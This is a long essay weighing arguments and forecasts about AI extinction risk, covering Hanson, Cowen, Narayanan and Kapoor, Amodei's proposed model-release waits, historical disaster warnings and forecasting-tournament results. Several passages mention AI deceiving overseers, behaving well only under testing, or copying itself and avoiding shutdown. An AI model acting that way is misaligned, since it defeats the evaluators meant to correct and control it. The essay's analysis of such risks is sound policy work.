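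The starship example is a good answer to anyone who finds ignorance comforting. It is less effective against Hanson, because it assumes that something vastly more powerful than everything around it will arrive. Hanson doubts that a single AI will ever become that powerful, and would say that we have seen no sign of one coming.

Cowen later asked for something more specific, a mathematical model of how AI is supposed to end the world. On the podcast announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argued that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of an uncertain risk. He said he had asked many well-informed people for such a model and found that nobody had made one in twenty years of discussion. People who worry about pandemics or the climate have models, so anyone can inspect the assumptions and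 test the results against data.

Some readers replied that several models existed, including one by Ajeya Cotra and David Roodman's model of economic growth. But those models forecast when powerful AI will arrive or how fast the economy will grow, and a person could accept them all without expecting AI to kill anyone. Another reader built a simple model in which AI systems at first become better aligned with what people want, then rapidly become less aligned once their ability to deceive people exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The reader sent it to Cowen and reported that they agreed it was cool but not actual evidence.

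They were right about that, but the same would be true of almost any model Cowen could get. Epidemiologists trust their models partly because they have fitted them to many epidemics, and there have been no AI takeovers to fit a model to. Cowen can fairly ask people who worry about AI to write down their assumptions and show what follows from them. But if he also wants their model tested against past cases, he is asking for something no model of an unprecedented event can provide, whether the event is likely or not.

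### Whether any default is neutral

Hanson made the opposite demand when he debated Liron Shapira in 2024. Shapira asked whether Hanson's way of forecasting, used at the dawn of humanity, would have predicted what humans went on to do. Hanson admitted a lot of uncertainty about AI, but said Shapira would have to explain why that uncertainty means a 50% chance that everyone dies within a generation. Alexander and Hanson are both right, because not knowing what will happen doesn't justify a tiny probability of doom or a large one.

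Giving 50% to every statement we know nothing about doesn't provide a neutral starting point for the two sides, because the probabilities can conflict. Alexander suggests 50% for cases of total uncertainty, such as when someone has to judge whether "bloxors are greeblic" without knowing what either word means. This sounds reasonable for one statement, but it has the same weakness as the principle of indifference. If "frindle" means both greeblic and plonkish, she can't give 50% each to bloxors being greeblic, plonkish and frindle unless she assumes that bloxors are either both greeblic and plonkish or neither.

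After much thought, Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, not 50%. He says that anyone who gives a figure other than 50% is relying on a specific case and ought to present it. It is fair to ask this of Cowen, who calls the risk only a "distant possibility", but the same demand applies equally to Alexander's 33%, which he doesn't derive in the essay.

The other candidates are no more neutral. Cromwell's rule excludes a probability of zero, and a base rate depends on the choice of reference class. So it seems that a person must give reasons for any probability they hold.

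The defaults that courts and regulators use are rules about what to do. A court presumes that a defendant is innocent because it considers punishing an innocent person worse than freeing a guilty one, and it would keep the rule even if most defendants were guilty. Drug regulators do the opposite with a new medicine, which can't be sold until its maker shows that it is safe. Uncertainty about the future can't by itself settle whether governments should treat AI more like the defendant or more like the drug, because the answer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

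### Probabilities as a basis for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it should be able to explain to the public any extinction forecast it acts on. They know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and they think all three fail for AI.

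A forecaster can argue inductively, from past cases. Insurers do this when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a somewhat different set of drivers might change the answer by 20%. For extinction from AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

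A forecaster can also argue deductively, from a model she trusts. In one story, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a burglar on a particular night at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the burglar is searching six plaster busts, one of which contains a jewel. Scientists have nearly as good a model for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable model of how technology and governments will develop.

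The remaining way is subjective judgment, and the judgments vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts and forecasters with a record of accuracy spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave answers close to zero.

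We can't use forecasters' track records to decide whose estimates of very small risks to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who is just as good except that she never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Showing that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

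They add that estimates of AI risk are probably too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They mention in a footnote that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set those reasons aside because the people who want to restrict freedom are the ones relying on high estimates.

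Much of this is convincing, and it fits the difficulties with reference classes and long chains of steps. But they also conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which goes further than the argument supports. A reader commented that the uncertainty applies to this claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about which policies would raise it. The same reader accepted their advice that governments should choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether those policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high.

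Their principle about freedom also applies to what developers impose on others. A company that builds a system which might kill everyone imposes that risk on other people based on its own controversial belief that the system is safe enough, and reasonable people can reject that belief. The principle explains why a government owes developers a justification, but not why developers should be exempt from giving one.

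### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, calls a risk *speculative* if we don't know whether the true risk is zero but could find out by observation or research. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but whether it would hit was already determined, and more measurements settled the question. They contrast this with a 10% risk of nuclear war in the next decade, which mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, so more observation would do little to resolve it. They class catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its makers never intended, as the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

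The AI Futures Project, whose writers include Alexander, took this to mean that governments should give such risks low priority, and replied that the distinction makes no sense because nobody has an objective probability for nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less and a quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put each risk, nuclear war or AI, at either 0% or 100%. The AI Futures Project conceded that AI is the harder case, but considered this a difference of degree.

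The AI Futures Project also gives an example of what can happen when people set aside a danger because it depends on unproven assumptions. On 3 March 2020, Cowen wrote a column about two schools of thought on COVID-19. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" thought the very bad scenarios were unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. Cowen leaned towards the growthers, who turned out to be right. One success proves little, and the AI Futures Project seems to recognise this, since it mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a possible counterexample. It asks only that people act on their best guess instead of treating great uncertainty as if it meant they were certainly safe.

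Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is more useful than this reply suggests, though it doesn't justify neglecting speculative risks. Astronomers pointed telescopes at YR4 because a few more nights of observation could show whether it was dangerous. If research could show whether the assumptions behind an AI catastrophe scenario are true, governments have a good reason to fund it now and to keep open the option of acting on the results.

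Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) later took a similar position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The paper sorts people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. Its authors think that many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, consider only AI's power, while others see the obstacles and try to preserve existing institutions. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. They plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, partly for early warning. They also want governments to rely on a broad range of defences, and think the most neglected is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and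 recover from it.

A country that can recover quickly from a cyberattack is better off whatever the chance of extinction, so a government can invest in resilience without first agreeing on a probability. But resilience would help much less against an AI system that had already overpowered the institutions meant to organise the recovery. Governments need at least a rough idea of how likely that danger is to decide on measures against it, which may be expensive.

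### Pascal's wager and the precautionary principle

One well-known way of reasoning seems to avoid the need for a good estimate by multiplying even a tiny probability by an enormous loss. In ordinary expected-value reasoning, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. In Pascal's wager, the reward for believing in God if God exists is infinite, so believing has infinite expected value whether the chance that God exists is one half or one in a trillion. Some people reason similarly about extinction because it would prevent all the lives that might otherwise follow. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that, on this view, existential risk should be everyone's top priority all the time.

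Infinite stakes also defeat the argument for slowing AI. If slowing AI has any chance of causing extinction, for example by delaying a cure for an engineered disease, then both options have an infinite expected loss and the calculation can't rank them. Huge but finite stakes create a similar problem. If extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives, changing its probability by one in a trillion changes the expected number of future lives by 10,000. Nobody could say whether a given law would raise or lower the risk by that amount.

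People who think the risk is 1% don't need this kind of reasoning. A 1% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting anyone not yet born. A 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a reliable estimate of 1% would warrant drastic measures, so they want someone to justify it.

The *precautionary principle* comes in weak and strong versions. Governments agreed to a weak one in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Strong versions forbid an action that might lead to disaster, whatever its benefits, until someone shows that it is safe.

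The philosopher Martin Peterson raised a formal objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He proved that a rule of always preferring the option less likely to have a fatal outcome conflicts with a few conditions that reasonable preferences seem to meet. The most important condition is that if an option improves what happens when nobody dies, the improvement can make up for some small enough increase in the chance of death. People accept this when they drive to see a friend. The rule would forbid an AI system that cured most cancers but raised the risk of human extinction from 1% to 1.0000001%. It would forbid the system however small the increase was, so it can never allow the trade-off that the condition requires.

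A defender of the rule could reject any trade-off involving extinction. But she would then have to base every large decision on tiny differences in risk that nobody can measure. She would also face the problem behind Sven Ove Hansson's symmetry tests, since a slowdown might lead to a disaster of its own. The Rio version avoids the objection because it only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, so people still have to ask whether a measure is worth its cost.

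That cost could be very high if Hanson is right that regulation would stop progress rather than delay it. He thinks worriers assume that a slowdown would spread the same total progress over a longer time. If an economy that grows by 3% a year is delayed by one year and then resumes that growth, it will always be about 3% smaller than it would have been. If regulation instead lowers its growth to 2% for fifty years, it will end up 39% smaller.

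People who care mainly about the very long term have a particular reason to take Hanson's fear seriously, because humanity could lose much of the future they want to protect if a slowdown became a permanent halt. But a society can reverse a bad law, unlike extinction, so his fear counts more against measures that would be hard to undo.

### A cheap measure and an expensive one

Suppose a government thinks there is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe and values avoiding one at 100 years of the world's economic output. It is considering two measures. Testing and monitoring advanced AI systems would cost a thousandth of a year's output and remove a twentieth of the risk. A long ban would cost three years' output in lost growth and remove half of the risk.

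| | Testing and monitoring | Long ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, in years of world output | 0.001 | 3 |
| Share of the risk removed | 5% | 50% |
| Expected benefit at a 2% credence, in years of output | 0.1 | 1 |
| Credence at which benefit equals cost | 0.02% | 6% |

The testing is worth a hundred times what it costs. The ban does ten times as much good as the testing, but costs three times what it is worth. Hanson, who puts the risk of doom below 1%, would reject the ban, and Shapira, who puts it at about 50%, would support it. Shapira should also want the testing, and so should Hanson unless he puts the risk below 0.02%.

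All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on some of them. If the government valued avoiding the catastrophe at 1,000 years of output, the ban would be worthwhile at any credence above 0.6%. Still, the example shows that people who disagree greatly about the risk can agree on a cheap measure, and that a more accurate probability mainly helps with decisions about expensive ones. It also suggests an answer to Narayanan and Kapoor. A government that rejects the ban under the original assumptions is acting as if the risk were below 6%, even if it refuses to put a number on it.

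The share of the risk that a measure removes matters as much as the risk itself, though people argue about it much less. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, doesn't show what any policy would change. We can ask what would happen if people did nothing about an asteroid, but there is no such baseline for AI because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, similarly rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

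### Waiting for concrete problems

Hanson advises saving the money until there are concrete systems to study. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he compares early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or addiction to social media. He also worries that if people warn of the danger too soon, the public will learn to ignore the warnings.

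Hanson concedes that this advice wouldn't suit a sudden foom. If the danger arrives all at once, at an unknown time, and nobody can influence it afterwards, only work done beforehand can help. If AI is on average two centuries away but equally likely to arrive in any year, the chance that it arrives next year is 1 in 200, which he considers high enough to justify doing something. But if progress consists of many small steps, and researchers can tell that they are only halfway, the chance for next year is far lower. He expects small steps because most innovation works that way. Even in academic research, the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations.

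So the value of waiting depends on whether a warning comes before people lose control. Keep the 2% credence and the loss of 100 years' output, and suppose that some measure would remove the whole risk at a cost of one year's output, either now or after a warning. If the danger is real, the warning has a 90% chance of coming in time. The expected cost of waiting is

0.02 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100) = 0.22 years,

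so waiting is much better than paying a full year now. If the chance of a timely warning is only 40%, the expected cost of waiting is 1.2 years, and it is better to act at once. The two options are equal when that chance is about one half. The example leaves out Hanson's point that people would know better what to do after a warning, which favours waiting, and the possibility that they would ignore it, which favours acting now.

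Shapira doubts the warning would come in time. After the 2024 debate, he asked readers to imagine tigers watching humans industrialise. The tigers would have a few decades to notice that the human economy was growing faster. But a species adapts by natural selection, which he says takes hundreds of thousands of years, so the tigers would react at least a thousand times too slowly. To save themselves, they would have had to act when humans were still small tribes telling stories around a fire. Shapira thinks people today are in the tigers' position, and that the early signs are already visible.

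Hanson had answered a similar comparison during the debate. He said that other species a million years ago were very bad at monitoring and coordinating, with no councils to watch for attacks and no central office to report crimes to. He also expects the next acceleration to take roughly five years, not a weekend, so he thinks people who track the right things will see it begin.

People can react faster than tigers evolve, but Hanson's answer requires them to track the right thing, which he admits is hard. He said that an observer who followed mammals as a group might have missed the rise of humans. For AI, he watches how quickly machines take over jobs and how much money goes to the companies that supply those machines. Those figures could change too late to serve as a warning if AI speeds up AI research first. Kapoor and colleagues' plan to measure automated AI research might provide an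 earlier one.

The time available is also uncertain. Past economic transitions, scaled to today's economy, suggest anything from about ten weeks to several years. Governments might be able to agree on rules and enforce them in several years, but almost certainly not in ten weeks. People would also have to cooperate once they saw the warning. Cowen thinks no form of international cooperation on AI is realistic. If he is right, Hanson's reassurance about coordination is much weaker.

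The AI Futures Project adds that people often regret having waited, and wish that earlier generations had prescribed antibiotics more sparingly or started building more houses decades ago. People understood the causes of those problems fairly well, so these examples don't refute Hanson's comparison with the year 1000. But that comparison has become less apt since 2019. Hanson advised working on control once people had concrete systems to test. AI systems can now carry out long tasks on their own, so following his advice today would mean putting much more effort into controlling them.

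### Waits of 60 to 90 days

Amodei opposes a general pause, but he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. That November he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

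The waits are meant to make a timely warning more likely by giving evaluators time to find problems in a model before it helps produce a more capable successor. The delay would also be fairly small. If a company would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months, adding a 90-day wait each time would lengthen the interval to about nine months. That would slow progress by a third at most, and by less if the company could do other useful work during the wait.

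Whether 90 days is long enough depends on what evaluators can find. They might well catch a model that misbehaves under ordinary testing, but they would have more trouble with one that recognises tests and behaves well during them, and a longer wait might not help. The rule would also need to cover rivals in other countries, who could use the time to catch up.

Some critics think Amodei is the wrong person to propose this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves (Axios,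 *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). A leading company does gain if the law makes it harder to overtake. But the waits would also hold back Anthropic's own strongest models, and government enforcement would partly address Karpf's question. Amodei's interest is a reason to have other people design the details, but it doesn't affect whether a wait would reduce the risk.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Amodei from the other direction, for asserting without really arguing that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job well. The value of the waits depends partly on that claim. A few extra months for each generation could be valuable if careful engineering can make very capable systems safe. If nobody knows how to do that, the extra months would mostly postpone the danger, unless evaluators could use their findings to persuade governments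 to stop the next model.

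## How past warnings and past forecasts turned out

Robin Hanson and his critics both appeal to history when they argue about how far to trust causal arguments. The four well-known cases below are warnings of large disasters whose outcomes we now know. In each case, past experience supported one forecast and a causal argument supported another.

| Warning | Past experience | Causal argument | Possible check at the time | Outcome |
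|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear explosion will ignite the air (1942) | No explosion had ever done so | Heat makes nitrogen nuclei fuse, which makes more heat | Calculate whether hot air loses energy faster than it gains it | Over 500 explosions in the atmosphere, no ignition |
| CFC gases will thin the ozone layer (1974) | Decades of apparently harmless use | Sunlight frees chlorine from the gases, and chlorine destroys ozone | Measure the reactions in a laboratory and look for chlorine compounds high in the air | A hole over Antarctica, reported in 1985 |
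| Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s (1967–68) | Harvests had roughly kept up with population | Population will outgrow the food supply | Look at field trials of new crops | Famines killed a few million people, and food per person rose |
| Machines will leave most people without work (1930s, 1960s, 1980s) | Displaced workers mostly found other jobs | Machines that can do any job leave none for people | List the jobs that machines can already do | Employment kept growing |

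### Burning air and thinning ozone

In the summer of 1942, a small group met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb, and the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that it could set the planet on fire. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, was horrified. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he thought it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

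Past explosions offered little reassurance, because none had been nearly as hot. Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, addressed the fear with a calculation. Fast electrons in very hot air radiate energy away, so a nuclear fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the electrons lose it. Bethe soon concluded that fusion would not produce energy that fast.

In 1946, a year after the first test, Teller and two colleagues wrote up a fuller calculation in the Los Alamos report LA-602. Wherever they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made the danger look worse. For example, nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed the nuclei always fuse on contact. Even then, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Inside Science quotes them as writing that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

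The margin was smaller at temperatures of about 100 billion degrees, where losses were only about 1.6 times gains. That is not very reassuring, since eight years later the Castle Bravo bomb exploded with nearly twice the highest yield its designers expected. But the three physicists also argued that a bomb would have to consume more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear fuel to heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms. They still recommended more work, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

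The ozone warning came from the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland in 1974. Manufacturers liked chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, for refrigerators and spray cans because these gases react with almost nothing. Molina and Rowland realised that this was the problem. Nothing in the lower air breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light, in a cycle of two reactions:

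Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single atom can destroy around 100,000 molecules of ozone.

Chemists could test each step of the argument that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer, and within a few years they had measured the reactions and found the expected compounds in the stratosphere. They had much more trouble predicting the size of the effect. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979 and 2% to 4% in 1984. In May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s.

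No model had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. The models left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds that form in the polar winter, and these reactions greatly increase the amount of active chlorine. Molina and Rowland were right about the mechanism, but official estimates greatly understated its effect over Antarctica, where it was strongest. Past experience didn't help predict the hole and even made it harder to detect. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software flagged them as probable errors because nobody had ever seen ozone so low.

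Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. NASA scientists later simulated what would have happened if CFC production had continued, and in the simulation about two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. A warning that people act on can look exaggerated afterwards, so we can't judge every warning by whether the disaster happened.

### Famine and mass unemployment

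In 1967 William and Paul Paddock published *Famine 1975!*, and a year later the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. World population was growing by about 2% a year, a rate that doubles it in 35 years. India had just had two failed monsoons and depended on American grain. Ehrlich thought India couldn't possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980.

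By 1980 India had nearly that many more people and imported far less grain than before. Its wheat harvest had risen from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, mainly because farmers planted short-stemmed varieties that the agronomist Norman Borlaug had developed in Mexico. Ehrlich and the Paddocks could have known about these varieties, because India bought 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966 and Mexican farmers had already greatly increased their yields.

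Much of Ehrlich's argument was extrapolation, although it looks causal. He extended the trend in population and assumed that the growth of harvests couldn't keep up. Anyone who had extended both trends would have made a better forecast. The mistake could also have led to many deaths, because the Paddocks recommended that the United States stop sending food to countries they considered beyond saving, including India.

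The automation scares that Hanson cites were wrong in a different way. In 1964 a group of economists, scientists and activists warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers and automatic machines would soon produce almost everything with hardly any human labour. The next year the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. American unemployment fell from about 5% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969.

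Most of these worriers were wrong about what machines would soon be able to do. Their other claim, that machines able to do everything would leave people without jobs, is untested because such machines have never existed. The scares are therefore good evidence that people used to overestimate progress in AI, but poor evidence about what would happen if that progress came.

### What the sound arguments had in common

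The ozone argument and the calculation against an atmospheric fire were both sound, and both relied on quantities that scientists could measure or at least put a limit on. Teller originally feared a runaway process without comparing it with the energy losses that would stop it. Once physicists made the comparison, they saw that the process would die out. Molina and Rowland checked from the start whether anything in the lower atmosphere would remove the gases before they reached the ozone layer.

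The foom scenario also describes a runaway process, so it needs the same kind of comparison. Each improvement an AI system makes to itself may help it find the next, but the next may also be harder to find. The process runs away only if the first effect is stronger. Someone who describes only the first effect has raised a possibility without testing it, as Teller had before Bethe calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

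Ehrlich's weakest step was his assumption about what people would do. Farmers, governments and plant breeders all had strong reasons to grow more food, but he treated their response as close to fixed, as if they were no more able to react to a forecast than nitrogen nuclei are. An argument for AI catastrophe includes steps about physical or technical processes and steps about human responses. Researchers can study what training does to a model much as chemists study a reaction. Predicting whether companies and governments would react in time is more like predicting harvests, and the people who expected no adequate response in that case were wrong. Governments also responded well to ozone depletion, but only after an unmistakable warning.

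One of the four warnings came true, but 25% is not a base rate for warnings of disaster, because people remember these four for being good stories. A writer could make warnings look very reliable by choosing asbestos, leaded petrol and thalidomide, or foolish by choosing polywater, Halley's Comet and the Large Hadron Collider. Calculating a real base rate would require the full count of such predictions that Hanson proposed in 2005.

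### Sudden jumps in technology

In 2020, the research group AI Impacts published a more systematic study of one part of the dispute, how often a technology suddenly leaps ahead of its own trend. Its researchers collected historical data on just under forty measures of technology, such as ship size, bridge length and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each new record, they asked how many years of progress at the earlier rate it would have taken to get that far. For example, if ships had been growing by 1 metre a year and a new ship was 150 metres longer than the last, that would be a jump of 150 years.

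They found ten events that clearly advanced at least one measure by more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the steamship Great Eastern, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than any before it. About a third of the measures had at least one jump of a century or more. On average, a measure had about a one in a thousand chance of such a jump in any given year.

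These figures are more likely to be too high than too low, because the researchers looked for technologies that people already suspected of jumping. But how often someone should expect to see a jump also depends on how many measures she follows. At one chance in a thousand per year, a single measure has about a 2% chance of a large jump over twenty years, while someone following a hundred independent measures should expect to see one every ten years. A sudden jump on one AI benchmark would therefore not be very surprising, and would be little evidence of a jump in AI as a whole.

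The study partly supports both Hanson and his critics. Hanson is right that large jumps are rare, and nobody who made one of the ten inventions went on to overpower the world. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and didn't use it to conquer anyone. But his critics can point out that the jumps did happen, sometimes with little warning, and that none of these inventions could work on its own successor.

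### The tournament of 2022

If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it. But researchers can ask people who have forecast other questions well and see whether they agree with the specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this on a large scale in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and which Narayanan and Kapoor cite.

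Of the 169 participants, 80 were *superforecasters*, generalists who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. The other 89 were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related subjects. All participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then worked in mixed teams. The institute offered money for accuracy and for written arguments that helped others. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet, it also paid people for correctly predicting other participants' answers.

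The table shows median forecasts for 2100. The overall figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and "specialists" in the last two rows means AI specialists.

| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
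| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and months of discussion hardly changed this. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) consider this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence carefully, but less so if they were seeking support for their existing beliefs. They add that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

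That pattern fits people who become less careful when nobody will catch their mistakes. It also fits people who sincerely believe, as Liron Shapira does, that AI will be fairly harmless until it passes some threshold, because they would make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. The pattern therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

Some participants gave more mundane explanations for the stalemate in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that written comment threads were suited to such a complicated subject. There were also often few specialists left to argue with, because 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

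The specialists' 3% may also not represent the views of AI researchers in general. About 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who agree to spend months discussing the end of the world may also be more open to the idea than colleagues who decline.

A side experiment with members of the public gives more reason to distrust such numbers. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the institute asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the specialists had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller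 effect could be as large as the gap between the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

### Why the two camps disagree

In 2023 the institute brought together a smaller group of people who disagreed strongly, to find out why. The worried participants, all specialists, gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%. The institute asked them to look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most.

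The best question found for narrowing the disagreement between the two groups was roughly whether an independent evaluator, such as METR, would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by about 1 percentage point. Neither group changed its views much during the discussions either.

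The groups' main disagreement was not about the next few years, and both thought extremely capable AI was likely before 2100. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the sceptics' median estimate rose to about 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly things would go wrong and how much time people would have to respond.

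The rest came from broader beliefs about how the world works. The sceptics tended to think that large changes happen slowly, that societies adapt, and that a claim as extraordinary as human extinction needs very strong evidence. The worried participants tended to think that a new and more capable kind of agent would make earlier experience a poor guide. Hanson and Shapira disagree in much the same way. If careful forecasters can't find a near-term observation that would settle most of this disagreement, more debate about the same evidence probably won't settle it either.

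### Who predicted AI progress better

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had expected slower progress in AI than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

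| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the specialists gave the true outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four results depend on how fast the same kind of language model improved, so the real ratio is much smaller, though it still clearly favours the specialists.

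Outside AI, by contrast, both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2024, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so the specialists made the larger error here. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

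Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple methods of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about quantities that change slowly, or about unlikely events that didn't happen.

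This supports trend reasoning, and Hanson could fairly cite it. But always predicting no change scores well on rare disasters until one happens. It would have scored very well on the Antarctic ozone layer before the ozone hole was reported in 1985.

Later forecasts have mostly repeated the tournament's error of underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts from roughly the previous eighteen months, including his own. Superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress, and AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Todd thinks a forecaster would have done well by taking what the company heads predicted for the next six months and allowing six to eighteen months for it.

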